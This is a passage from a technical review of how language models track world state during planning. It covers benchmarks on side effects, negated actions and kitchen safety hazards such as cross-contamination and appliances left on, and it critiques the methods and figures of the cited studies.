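| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o-mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
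| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o-mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

In 71% to 78% of these runs, the agent's tracked state went wrong before its first invalid action, by a median of two steps in every row. Average agreement with the true state was 79% to 88% three steps before that action and 37% to 46% when it occurred. Song and Cai conclude that the agent was acting on an incorrect picture of the world, not simply choosing badly.

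This is the most direct evidence that tracking errors come before planning errors, but it should be read with caution. The percentages leave out runs in which the agent made an invalid move while its record was still mostly right and the record never fell below half. Those runs are the most likely to show the agent choosing badly despite a mostly accurate record. The percentages also leave out runs in which the record failed but every action remained possible, as in the kitchen where the burner stays on.

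The timing is also less clear than the median lead of two steps makes it look. Two steps before the first invalid action, the average record still matched 63% to 73% of the true state, well above the threshold for state failure. The median and this average can both be right only if the runs differed a lot, with some records badly wrong and others nearly intact, or if some records failed early and then partly recovered.

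The corrupted record probably led to invalid actions, because the agent chose its actions by reading that record. But the timing alone doesn't prove this. The same model updated the record and chose the actions, so a difficult task could have impaired both separately, with errors appearing in the record first. Researchers could test this by replacing the record with the true state partway through a run and checking whether the invalid actions stop.

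### Doubts about a sudden collapse

Song and Cai compare the loss of tracking to water boiling, because the agent copes until the task passes a critical size and then suddenly fails. They argue that errors building up gradually would cause a smooth decline instead.

A small drop in accuracy per step can also cause a steep fall in success. If one mistake ruins a 40-step run, and a larger state lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 95%, the chance of success drops from 67% to 13% without any sudden change in the model's tracking. The sizes in the main experiment also double each time, which can make a gradual decline look sudden. Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle for their main tests partly because both models had shown a sharp drop on it in a trial. It was the only candidate that met their criteria, so it can't show how common such drops are.

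The study's claim that stronger models break later does not match its own estimates. With dependency at its lowest level, success in StatefulPuzzle collapsed at an estimated state size of 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 14.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, yet it had the highest estimate, and Haiku 4.5 is the newest of the four but came third. The estimates may reflect how well each model worked with this particular agent design as much as how many facts it could hold. None of the four was a leading model when the study came out, and all are well behind the best models of December 2026.

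### Valid plans of over a thousand steps

Results from automated planning show how much further stronger models can go. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three models on 360 new problems from eight standard planning domains, including Blocksworld, in which the planner rearranges towers by moving one block at a time. The problems were written in PDDL, the planning language described earlier. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without tools, and a program checked whether every action in the plan was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

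GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 problems, and LAMA, a well-established planning program that works by search, solved 204. In Blocksworld, GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 28. The models also produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, produced a valid Blocksworld plan of 1,122 steps. They also mention an earlier plan of 1,194 steps from Corrêa and colleagues, but that figure is the length of the longest plan by LAMA, a classical planner. A model that was 99% accurate per step and couldn't correct mistakes would complete 1,122 steps about once in 80,000 attempts. So either Gemini's error rate per step was far below 1%, or it corrected mistakes in its reasoning before giving the plan.

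The problem behind that plan had several hundred blocks, arranged in 78 towers of five to eight blocks each. Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded in StatefulPuzzle with a state size of 20. The gap is due partly to better models and partly to how little the blocks interact. To reach one block, the planner has to remove those above it and can ignore all the other towers. Published summaries of Gemini's reasoning show it listing the blocks above a target and clearing them one by one. In successful plans of every length, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest possible plan, which Bohnet and colleagues take as a sign that it was working through the problem step by step.

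When the towers depended more on one another, Gemini found valid plans no less often, but fewer of them were as short as possible. In the simpler version, each tower contained one block that the goal required. Gemini found a valid plan for 14 of 43 problems, and nine of those plans were as short as possible. In the harder version, each tower contained two such blocks, so the planner had to keep returning to the same towers. Gemini found a valid plan for 18 of 50 problems, including the one with 1,122 steps, but only five plans were as short as possible.

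The long plans were not reliable either. In problems that required digging a block out of a very tall tower, Gemini succeeded at 373 and 479 steps but failed at 301 and 455. A small chance of error at each step would produce uneven results like these. A very long valid plan shows that a model can keep track for that long, but not that it usually will.

Newer models still do worse on longer sequences when they have to build the world themselves. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which each stage causes the next. In one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra without a coding tool and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with one scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra with a coding tool held up best.

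### What fully stated rules make easier

A PDDL problem lists every object, every relevant fact at the start, and every precondition and effect of every action, so the update rule gives the next state exactly. A recipe leaves much of this out. A model reading "fry the onions" has to infer the pan, the burner and the heat before it can track any of them.

The Blocksworld rules also contain no processes that continue by themselves. A block stays where it is until the planner moves it, whereas water keeps heating after the cook walks away. Even when models have the full rules, the names used in a problem still affect their performance. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all the objects, facts and actions with random strings, GPT-5 dropped from 205 solved problems to 152, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, from 157 to 93. The change does not affect LAMA. Gemini 2.5 Pro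 dropped only from 155 to 146, but it needed much more reasoning.

Even with complete rules, applying a step correctly is only part of planning. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested small open models on 1,040 questions about planning problems and found two fairly separate abilities. The first, judging whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, improved with larger models and with written reasoning. The second, which includes judging whether any sequence of actions could produce a given state, hardly improved with either. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the leading models may differ. To rule out a hazard in advance, a planner would also need the second ability, because it would have to judge whether any sequence of the available steps could lead to that hazard.

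## Side effects, and steps that change nothing

Kitchen tasks don't come with a full list of each action's effects, as Blocksworld does. Many kitchen hazards come from effects that no recipe step states, such as the contamination of a lemon.

### Side effects, direct effects and processes

A step's direct effects are the changes in the update rule's two lists, del(*a*) and add(*a*). A side effect is a change that is in neither list but follows from the direct effects through some general rule about the world. *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes side effects as consequences that follow from background knowledge but are not stated in any action rule. When the cook carries the pot to the table, the pot's new place is a direct effect, and the peas' new place is a side effect because things in a container move with it.

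Unlike a side effect, a process takes time, so the two differ in what has changed just after the step. The peas are already on the table, but the water on a newly lit burner is still cold.

The same change can be a side effect in one description of a step and a direct effect in another. If someone rewrites the step as "carry the pot and everything in it to the table", moving the peas becomes a direct effect. Rewriting the step this way solves the problem only for the consequences the writer thought of.

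A general rule can also allow more than one outcome. Suppose a burner holds only one pot, and the cook's next step puts a second pot on a burner already in use. Either the first pot comes off, which is a side effect, or the step is impossible and nothing changes. *Alternating Abduction and Planning* gives an abstract example in which the rule fits both outcomes equally well, so whoever describes the domain has to choose between them.

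### One placement, several changes

An example is the rule that whatever touches a contaminated surface becomes contaminated. A knife and a lemon are lying on a clean chopping board, and the cook puts a piece of raw chicken on the board.

| Fact | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: place | packet | board | direct effect |
| Board | clean | contaminated | touches the chicken |
| Knife | clean | contaminated | touches the board |
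| Lemon | clean | contaminated | touches the board |

The instruction names only the chicken and the board. To get the last two rows, a reader has to keep applying the rule to its own results until it adds nothing new. A reader who applies it only once stops at the board. The recipe may never have mentioned the knife, since writers often assume tools without naming them.

The cook now moves the chicken to a pan. The chicken is no longer on the board, but the board, knife and lemon stay contaminated until somebody washes them. Other side effects end with their cause. For example, a block with another block on top is not clear, but it becomes clear as soon as the upper block is removed. A model therefore has to know which side effects a step has and whether each one outlasts its cause. If it assumes the board is clean once the chicken is gone, it could write a plan that has the cook slice salad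 there.

### Tests with and without side effects

Handa, Dolin and colleagues (2024) describe *ActionReasoningBench* as the first benchmark to test how language models handle the side effects of actions. They described eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld, in ordinary English. The test set has 3,498 questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions. Some questions are true or false, and others require the model to write out an answer.

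There are six types of question. The model has to give the properties of one object, describe the whole state, judge which actions are possible, work out what an action changes, count something, or combine several of these tasks.

Most of the questions use the domains without extra rules. A separate set adds rules that produce side effects, and it includes only questions about objects, whole states and the effects of actions. In this set's version of Blocksworld, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. A clear block on the table is stable. A stable block can be painted if the hand is empty, and a paintable block with nothing on top is on display.

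In one of their examples, block 2 stands alone on the table and the hand is empty, so block 2 is paintable and on display. Someone then lifts block 3 off block 7. This clears block 7 but also fills the hand, so block 2 is no longer paintable or on display, even though the step does not involve block 2.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the set with side effects. Both models could reason in writing.

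| Actions | GPT-4o, full answer | o1-preview, full answer | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 81 | 86 |
| 10 | 0 | 23 | 57 | 79 |
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 57 | 71 |

GPT-4o gave no correct full answers, and o1-preview got 18.4% right overall, which works out to 7 of 38. On the same three types of question without the added rules, GPT-4o's full answers were right 67% to 88% of the time, depending on the type and the number of actions.

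The score of zero overstates the weakness, because a full answer has to list every relevant property, including the false ones. A model that works out three side effects and forgets a fourth gets no credit. When GPT-4o only had to judge whether a statement was true after one action, it was right 81% of the time, but after 10 or 19 actions it was not much better than chance.

Handa and colleagues read the answers and found that GPT-4o often left out the new properties, even though the prompt defined them. They suspect the model had seen the original planning problems in training and was repeating the effects it remembered. o1-preview identified most of the new properties but had trouble with the false ones. Models in the main test similarly scored about 12 percentage points lower on questions about what is not true.

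As sequences grew longer in the main test, accuracy stayed level for facts that actions change directly. It fell for facts that depend on other facts and for facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected.

### Listing effects compared with recognising them

Both models are now two years old, and there appear to be no published scores for newer models on the side-effect questions. Newer results on direct effects show the same gap between recognising a change and listing it.

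ACPBench, the source of the update rule used throughout, includes a test of single steps across 13 domains, one of them a simulated household. Given a state and one action, the model has to say what is true afterwards. Kokel and colleagues drew the questions from four groups of facts:

- facts that were true and stay true
- facts that were true and become false
- facts that were false and become true
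- facts that were false and stay false

The actions have no side effects in the strict sense, because everything outside the two lists stays the same. With two worked examples and written reasoning, GPT-4o answered 95% of the true-or-false questions and 90% of the multiple-choice ones correctly. o1-preview scored 98% and 96%. So by late 2024, the leading models could nearly always recognise the direct effects of one step.

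*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) removed the answer options. With a few exceptions, every model tested scored below 65% on every type of task. Huang and colleagues used this harder version to study small open models. On questions about the result of one action, their models averaged 46% when they had to write the answer, about 83% with multiple choice and about 85% with true or false. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two largest models, reached 76% on the written answers with step-by-step reasoning and 82% with an added memory.

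Part of the problem may be that some of the information models need is present in their activations but doesn't reach their answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Qwen models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. For questions about the result of one action, the probes were right 88% of the time. In 45% of all cases, the probe was right and the model's own judgement was wrong.

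For hazards, the written answers are a better guide than the true-or-false ones. When a planner puts raw chicken on a board, no one asks it whether the lemon is contaminated, so it has to identify that risk unprompted.

### Updating the state one action at a time

In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tried to improve these scores by changing the procedure instead of the model. A language model first extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question. Then, in a separate call for each action, the model receives the current state and a description of the domain, checks whether the action is possible, and writes out the new state of every object. A last call compares the final state with the question.

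They tested the method on seven of the eight ActionReasoningBench domains, leaving out Blocksworld because they covered it with another benchmark. GPT-4o's average accuracy on the effects of actions rose from 78% with a plain prompt to 95% with the method, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 79% to 97%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 71% to 67%, so a weak model may gain nothing from the extra calls. The method also did badly in one domain with a long list of connected locations, where GPT-4o's score on questions about the whole state dropped from 80% to 53%.

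These figures do not show whether the method handles side effects, because Wu and Liu give no separate score for the side-effect questions and their final call answers only true or false. Their domain descriptions also state some side effects outright. In the warehouse domain, for example, the description of lifting a crate says that whatever was underneath it becomes clear, so the model can read this effect from the prompt instead of inferring it.

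Even so, some of the errors were missed side effects. After moving a block off another block and onto the table, a model recorded the moved block as clear but not the block that had been under it. In other cases, a model changed the recorded state of an object unrelated to the action.

They also found wrong answers in the ActionReasoningBench key. One sequence marked as possible has a hoist put down a crate it is not holding. They corrected the errors they noticed but could not check every question. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not strictly comparable, and small differences in the original results deserve little weight.

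### Steps that do not happen

The opposite mistake is to update the state when nothing has changed. A model can make this mistake when a text mentions an action that nobody carries out, that someone refuses to carry out, or that is impossible. In each case the burner's state should stay the same, even though the text contains the words "switch off" and "burner".

Sar, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation*, built a benchmark called MCST around the first of these cases. In a typical story, Emma picks up a book and later "does not place it on the shelf". The question is who has the book. The benchmark has 100,847 questions across five levels of difficulty, set in 12 kinds of place, such as homes, offices and restaurants. The models only read and answer. Level 1 stories have two people, three objects and three to five actions, none of them negated. Level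 5 stories have up to 25 actions, about 40% of them negated, and people also move around a grid.

GPT-4o, the best of 14 models, was right 59% of the time overall, but its accuracy fell from 78% at level 1 to 35% at level 5. People averaged 94%. It's unclear how much of the drop comes from negation, because the levels also get harder in other ways. Matched stories with and without negated actions give better evidence of its effect. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.4% without negated actions to 49.3% with them, and four other models lost between 23.4 and 24.2 points each. Such similar losses are surprising in models from five different companies, and may partly reflect how the stories were generated.

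Sar and colleagues also sorted 500 errors by hand. In 47% of them, the model had treated a negated action as done. The same mistake accounted for 11% of people's errors, which were more often counting mistakes.

Telling the models what to do helped only a little. GPT-4o scored 54.2% when it answered directly and 58.1% when asked to reason step by step. A prompt that explicitly said to leave the state unchanged after any action containing "does not" raised the score to 59.3%. In about a fifth of the failed reasoning texts, the model correctly identified an action as negated but then recorded its result anyway.

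All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was built to reason at length before answering, so the leading models of December 2026 may do much better. The cause of the errors is unknown. Tang and colleagues found a remove tag that attaches to an object even when the removal is impossible. This tag would produce similar errors, but nobody seems to have looked for it in negated sentences.

The evidence on impossible actions comes from the planning benchmarks. ActionReasoningBench includes questions about whether a sequence of actions can be carried out and which action fails first. On true-or-false questions of this type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93% with one action to 67% with 19. Listing every possible action is harder. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B did this correctly 39% of the time with written reasoning. Wu and Liu found that models, GPT-4o-mini in particular, also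 rejected possible actions because they invented preconditions.

None of these benchmarks covers refusals. If a household robot asks someone to switch off the burner and the person says no, the log contains a request with an action and an object, but the burner is still on.

### Which errors hide a hazard

"Do not switch off the burner yet" carries more information than the sentences in MCST. It implies that the burner is on, leaves it on, and suggests that someone will need to switch it off later. A model that treats the action as done records the burner as off, which hides the hazard. If it makes the same mistake with "do not switch on the burner yet", it records the burner as on and raises a false alarm.

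What matters is therefore whether the missed or imagined change would have made the kitchen safer or more dangerous.

| What happens | Model's mistake | Model's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not switch off the burner yet" | treats it as done | burner off | hidden hazard |
| "Do not switch on the burner yet" | treats it as done | burner on | false alarm |
| The cook turns the knob, but it is broken and the burner stays lit | treats it as done | burner off | hidden hazard |
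| The cook switches off the burner | invents a precondition and rejects the step | burner on | false alarm |
| Raw chicken goes on the board | misses the side effect | lemon clean | hidden hazard |
| The cook shuts the main gas valve | misses the side effect | burner on | false alarm |

The benchmarks count both kinds of error the same way. The 47% in MCST includes people who did not put down a book and people who did not pick one up, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of missed hazards.

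The two kinds of error also differ in how long they are likely to last. A false alarm sends the cook to check the stove, which corrects the mistake. If the burner is wrongly recorded as off, nothing prompts anyone to check. The planner also omits the later step of switching the burner off, which the word "yet" implied, so the burner stays on after the meal.

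## How a hazard goes unnoticed in a written plan

A planner can leave a burner on even when it has correctly tracked that the burner is lit. It may fail to classify a lit, empty burner as dangerous, or it may classify it correctly and still write no step to remove the danger. Researchers need an exact test of whether a state is dangerous before they can work out how far tracking errors explain missed hazards.

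### Hazard conditions as tests on the state

*SafetyALFRED* (2026), a study of household planning by models that take images as well as text, defines each hazard as a function *h*(*s*). The function equals 1 if the state *s* is dangerous and 0 if it is not. For the hot peas, it could be

*h*(*s*) = 1 if the burner is on and nothing is standing on it, otherwise 0

After steps 3 to 6 of that recipe, the burner is on but the pot is on top of it, so *h*(*s*) is 0. Step 7 removes the pot from the burner, and *h*(*s*) becomes 1 even though the step doesn't change the burner itself. Each hazard has a corrective action, such as switching the burner off, and the agent must keep choosing that action until *h*(*s*) returns to 0.

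Sometimes the danger lies in an action. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, therefore use two kinds of rule in SafePlan-Bench, their test of household plans. Process rules check each action *aᵢ* against the state just before it, and termination rules check the state after the last step:

plan is safe = (every *aᵢ* is safe in state *sᵢ₋₁*) and (final state *sₙ* is safe)

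Pouring floor cleaner straight onto the floor breaks a process rule because someone could slip. Leaving the stove on after cooking a meal breaks a termination rule.

*SafeMind* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds order and timing. Its factual constraints must hold in every state, for example that no hand is inside a machine while the blade spins. Causal constraints require one action before another, such as releasing the pressure before opening a pressure cooker. Temporal constraints set a time window, such as turning off the stove within two steps. The pressure cooker rule can also be written as a test on the state, since opening the cooker is dangerous only while the pressure is high. A time limit can be written that way only if the state includes a clock, such as the number of steps since the stove went on.

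### Three links between the state and a safe plan

To avoid a hazard by reasoning about it, a planner must have a correct picture of the state, recognise that the state is dangerous, and write a step that prevents or removes the danger. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of 100 plans pass each of these three stages. Each percentage applies only to the plans that passed the previous stage.

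| Link | Chance of success | Plans still on course | Hazards missed at this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is right | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| The danger is recognised | 80% | 72 | 18 |
| The plan deals with it | 75% | 54 | 18 |

The overall chance of avoiding the hazard is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54, so the planner misses it in 46 out of 100 plans. Perfect tracking would reduce the misses only to 40, because four of the ten plans with tracking errors would still fail at a later link. If the planner recognised the danger only 10% of the time, perfect tracking would raise the chance of avoiding the hazard only from 6.75% to 7.5%.

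A finished plan shows whether the hazard is there but not which link failed. Song and Cai found that an agent's state record usually fails before its first impossible action, but leaving a burner on is never an impossible action, so their finding does not settle which link failed in a plan that does so. There is also evidence that the later links fail by themselves. In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) gave models a complete description of the starting state, and even those that reliably recognised dangerous actions often wrote dangerous plans.

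### Habits that need no tracking

A planner can also avoid a hazard without going through any of the three links, since it may end with "turn off the heat" simply because recipes often do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of plans include the step out of habit and the other 30% depend on the three links above. The share of plans that leave the stove on is then

0.30 × 0.46 = 0.138

or about 14%. Perfect tracking would reduce it only to 12%. A planner that rarely leaves the stove on may therefore be tracking very little.

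Habitual steps work best for hazards that recipes routinely deal with, but few recipes end with a reminder to throw away the lemon that touched the chopping board. Such steps can also fail when something in the kitchen is unusual, for instance if the cook has lit two burners and the usual last step turns off only one.

### A simulated kitchen that follows contamination

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a test specifically for latent failures, which are faults that don't stop any step from being carried out. Its simulated kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 realistic combinations of an action with the things it acts on. The recipes come from WikiHow and Instructables, two websites of how-to instructions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, drafted most of the preconditions and effects, and the researchers corrected them.

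The 100 cooking tasks range from toast with custard yogurt to red velvet cupcakes and average 26.6 actions and 31.5 objects each. The model receives every object's starting state and place, and every action's preconditions and effects. It then writes the whole plan at once, without feedback, and the plan must end with serving the dish.

A program called the executor then follows the plan line by line while keeping the true state:

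1. It checks that the action and the objects exist.
2. It checks the preconditions and records each false one as an immediate failure.
3. It updates the state, including side effects. Raw meat or a dirty vegetable contaminates any surface it touches, and that surface contaminates the next food placed on it.

After the last step, the executor checks whether any ingredient is contaminated, unwashed, or unsafe to eat because it is uncooked, and whether any appliance is still on. Each of these faults counts as a latent failure. Cooking removes contamination, so a carrot that touched the dirty board counts only if nobody cooks it afterwards. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later step could fix it. For example, raw chicken juice on a salad is irreversible, but a stove left on can still be turned off.

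In the published pseudocode, the executor continues after an immediate failure and applies the impossible step's effects anyway, so the results can include latent failures from plans that no robot could complete. The audit is also narrower than the researchers' definition of a latent failure. None of its checks would catch their example of a cake made without baking powder.

### Results for six models

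Lu and colleagues ran the tests in March 2026, and newer versions have since replaced the leading models. The first three columns of figures give the number of plans out of 100, and the last three give the average number of failures per plan.

| Model | No errors | Any immediate failure | Any latent failure | Immediate per plan | Latent per plan | Irreversible per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
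| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 74 | 56 | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 66 | 32 | 1.97 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 85 | 29 | 2.64 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 99 | 52 | 5.44 | 1.09 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 96 | 48 | 4.88 | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 99 | 46 | 4.42 | 1.73 | 1.46 |

No model wrote more than 17 plans without an error, and 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure, depending on the model. A model can make fewer immediate failures, where a step cannot be carried out, without making fewer latent ones, which leave the kitchen unsafe at the end. GPT-5.4 made about a third as many immediate failures as Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, but about the same number of latent failures.

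The averages also combine different kinds of fault. Claude Opus 4.6 had 106 latent failures concentrated in 29 plans, probably because one dirty surface can contaminate several ingredients and the audit counts each one. GPT-5.4 had 111 in 56 plans. Subtracting the irreversible failures leaves three reversible ones for Opus and 56 for GPT-5.4. Most of these are probably appliances left on, since the audit's other checks concern food. Opus may have tracked appliances better, or it may have had a stronger habit of switching them off.

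### Dirty boards, unwashed eggs and lit stoves

Two annotators sorted the latent failures by cause into three groups. The most common cause was the spread of a state from one object to another, as when someone following the plan would slice raw meat on a board and then use the same board for vegetables. The second was an unstated precondition that recipe writers take for granted, such as washing a dirty eggshell before cracking the egg. The third was failing to deal with something after reaching the goal, such as leaving the oven on when the food is served.

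Lu and colleagues attribute the first group to a failure to simulate how contamination spreads. That may be right, but the annotators could judge only from the plans. A model would write the same plan whether it failed to track the board's contamination or tracked it but didn't treat it as a hazard. Poor tracking is a less likely explanation for the eggs, because the description given to the model already lists the egg as dirty. The annotators agreed fairly well overall, and most of their disagreements were about whether a failure belonged to the first group or the second.

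One of GPT-5.4's plans, for a dish with bacon, egg, bread and parmesan, contains two of these faults. The plan never switches off the stove, and it lets the raw bacon contaminate the bread through the cook's hands. The cook picks up the bacon at step 14, puts it in the pan at step 16, picks up the bread with unwashed hands at step 46, and adds the parmesan at step 53. The step that picks up the bread doesn't mention the cook's hands, so to notice the problem, a planner has to remember what they touched 30 steps earlier.

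With a different prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a plan that passed the audit. The cook handles the bread and parmesan first, picks up the bacon at step 27 and switches off the stove at step 52. This order prevents the contamination without handwashing. The model could have produced it by tracking the state of the cook's hands, or by following a general rule to handle ready-to-eat food before raw meat, which requires no tracking.

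### Prompting for tracking and for safety separately

The improved plan came from a prompt called counterfactual foresight. Before writing each step, the model has to consider what the agent is holding, where everything is, which containers are open and which appliances are on. It then checks the step's preconditions and effects and looks for food hazards. Finally, it checks that the plan leaves everything in a safe state.

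Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the tracking instructions and the safety checks separately to find out which parts of the prompt mattered. The figures below are failures per plan, and the last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Prompt | Immediate | Latent | Latent, irreversible | Latent, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| State tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
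| Safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Prompting for state tracking cut immediate failures by 61% but did not change latent failures. The safety checks halved latent failures and barely changed immediate ones. This suggests that poor tracking of the kitchen's state is not the main cause of latent failures, because prompting for state tracking should otherwise have reduced them too.

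The result is most informative for appliances. The full prompt asks which appliances are on. That question is presumably in the tracking half, although Lu and colleagues publish only the full version. A model that answers it correctly at the end of the plan has identified that the stove is on. Yet reversible failures, which probably mostly involve appliances, did not decrease. This suggests that models fail to recognise the danger or to act on it.

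The result is less conclusive for contamination, because the tracking questions cover hands, places, containers and appliances but not what is contaminated. The experiment shows that tracking the ordinary facts of a kitchen does not prevent contamination. Nobody seems to have tested what happens in this kitchen when the model must also list every contaminated object before each step.

The safety checks may help partly by improving tracking. One check is whether the plan uses the same board for raw meat and vegetables without cleaning it in between. Tang and colleagues found that models work out much of a box's contents only when a question names the box. A question about the board could likewise prompt a model to work out the board's state.

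The last row suggests that tracking helps once the safety checks are in place. Multiplying the links predicts this, since knowing that the stove is on is useful only to a planner that will act on it. Adding tracking reduced latent failures from 0.55 to 0.34 per plan, and nearly all of the improvement was in reversible failures. But the difference is 21 failures over 100 plans, which could be partly chance.

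### Step-by-step updates and what they contained

Lu and colleagues also tested ReAct and Inner Monologue, two methods that give the model information from the executor after every step. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. With GPT-5.4, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06 with ReAct and 0.28 with Inner Monologue. But latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 with ReAct and 1.91 with Inner Monologue.

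The model left more hazards than before, even though it was getting updates on the true state. How strongly this counts against tracking as the cause depends on what the updates contained. The executor stores contamination as an attribute of each object, so it could have reported that the board was contaminated, but Lu and colleagues do not list the contents of the updates. They write that the loop gives no signal of latent failures, which suggests that the updates left contamination out, but it could also mean only that no error message appeared.

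If the updates reported contamination, the model had the relevant fact but did not use it, so the fault lies in the later links. If they did not, the result shows only that telling a model about blocked steps does not help it find hazards that do not block any step. Farag and colleagues also saw no significant benefit from ReAct in preliminary tests, but their models already had all the relevant information before the first step.

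Appliances are again easier to interpret, because the model chose the step that switched each one on. Plans made with ReAct average 1.22 reversible failures, more than twice as many as those made with the plain prompt. Lu and colleagues suggest that replanning after an error adds steps, which give the model more chances to leave something in a bad state. Alternatively, a model asked repeatedly for the next step may concentrate on reaching the goal and stop when it gets there.

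### Weaknesses in the comparison

In the study, the full prompt reduced latent failures by up to 72%, but the prompt was not the only change for the two models that improved most, which were also allowed more reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning, plain prompt | Reasoning, full prompt | Latent per plan, plain | Latent per plan, full | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | on | 1.06 | 0.30 | 72% |
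| GPT-5.4 | low | high | 1.11 | 0.34 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | same setting | same setting | 0.50 | 0.37 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | same setting | same setting | 1.66 | 1.23 | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | off | off | 1.73 | 1.32 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | off | off | 1.09 | 0.92 | 16% |

The last four rows are the fairer test of the prompt, with reductions of 16% to 26%. The gap between the two groups does not measure the effect of reasoning, because GPT-5.4 and Opus may just be better at following a long list of checks.

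The same uncertainty affects the separate tests of tracking and safety checks, because Lu and colleagues do not say how much reasoning GPT-5.4 could use with each half of the prompt. If both halves ran at the same reasoning setting, the comparison is fair, and the safety checks left about half as many latent failures as the tracking instructions (0.55 against 1.13). If the tracking instructions ran with high reasoning, the finding is stronger, because neither the extra reasoning nor the tracking reduced latent failures.

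The plain prompt also includes an instruction to track the state carefully, along with reminders that the agent can hold only one object and must open a container before taking anything out. The experiment therefore compares a brief tracking instruction with a detailed one, so it doesn't show how the model would perform without any such instruction.

The full prompt also mentions the hazards that the audit looks for, including unwashed fruit, shared cutting boards and uncooked eggs. The improvement therefore shows that models can avoid hazards when someone names them, but it is weaker evidence that they can avoid hazards nobody thought to put in the prompt.

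Another method in the study, Self-Refine, has the model write a plan and then correct it using a checklist that includes turning off every heat source. This reduced latent failures to 0.40 per plan for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for Opus, and the only ones left were irreversible. Opus had slightly fewer latent failures overall with this method than with the full prompt. For Gemini 3 Flash, latent failures rose from 0.50 to 0.74 per plan.

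Lu and colleagues compare GPT-5.4 with the plain and full prompts on all 100 tasks in both their main results and a significance test, but the figures differ without explanation. The main results give a drop of 0.77 latent failures per plan, while the significance test gives 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.82. The figures for the other kinds of failure don't match either. For all failures together, the drop of 2.05 in the main results is outside the test's interval of 1.02 to 1.97. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Both show a clear improvement, but its size is uncertain.

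The tracking result, a change from 1.11 to 1.13, may have a similar margin of error, about 0.24 either way. If so, tracking alone could have reduced latent failures by up to a fifth without the experiment detecting it, but it is unlikely to have halved them, as the safety checks did.

### Hazards left in the final state

SafePlan-Bench gives some support to the idea that planners are worst at avoiding hazards that remain after the task. It has 2,027 household tasks in eight hazard categories, such as fires, falls and water damage, and a program maps actions and the final properties of objects to these categories. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, wrote safe plans for 82% to 83% of the tasks, depending on the agent design. Across all the methods that Huang and colleagues compared, violations of the termination rules, which cover the final state, far outnumbered violations of the process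 rules, which cover the actions. They conclude that models can learn to avoid immediately dangerous actions but have trouble with dangers that build up over a long sequence.

The way the test was made may partly explain the imbalance. The first hazards, including refrigerators left open, were collected by running agents on existing household tasks. Language models then generated similar tasks, so the benchmark contains many of the mistakes those agents were already making. The program's rules also determine how many final states and actions can count as dangerous.

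CAPSafe's scenes also contain expired food, dirty plates and metal spoons in microwaves. There, by contrast, an average of 67% of each model's unsafe runs had hazards only while the plan was being carried out. The exception was the strongest model, Gemini 3 Pro, for which 62% of unsafe runs came from hazards left at the end. Leaving a safe final state may therefore remain difficult after a model has become good at avoiding dangerous actions, but this is based on only one model.

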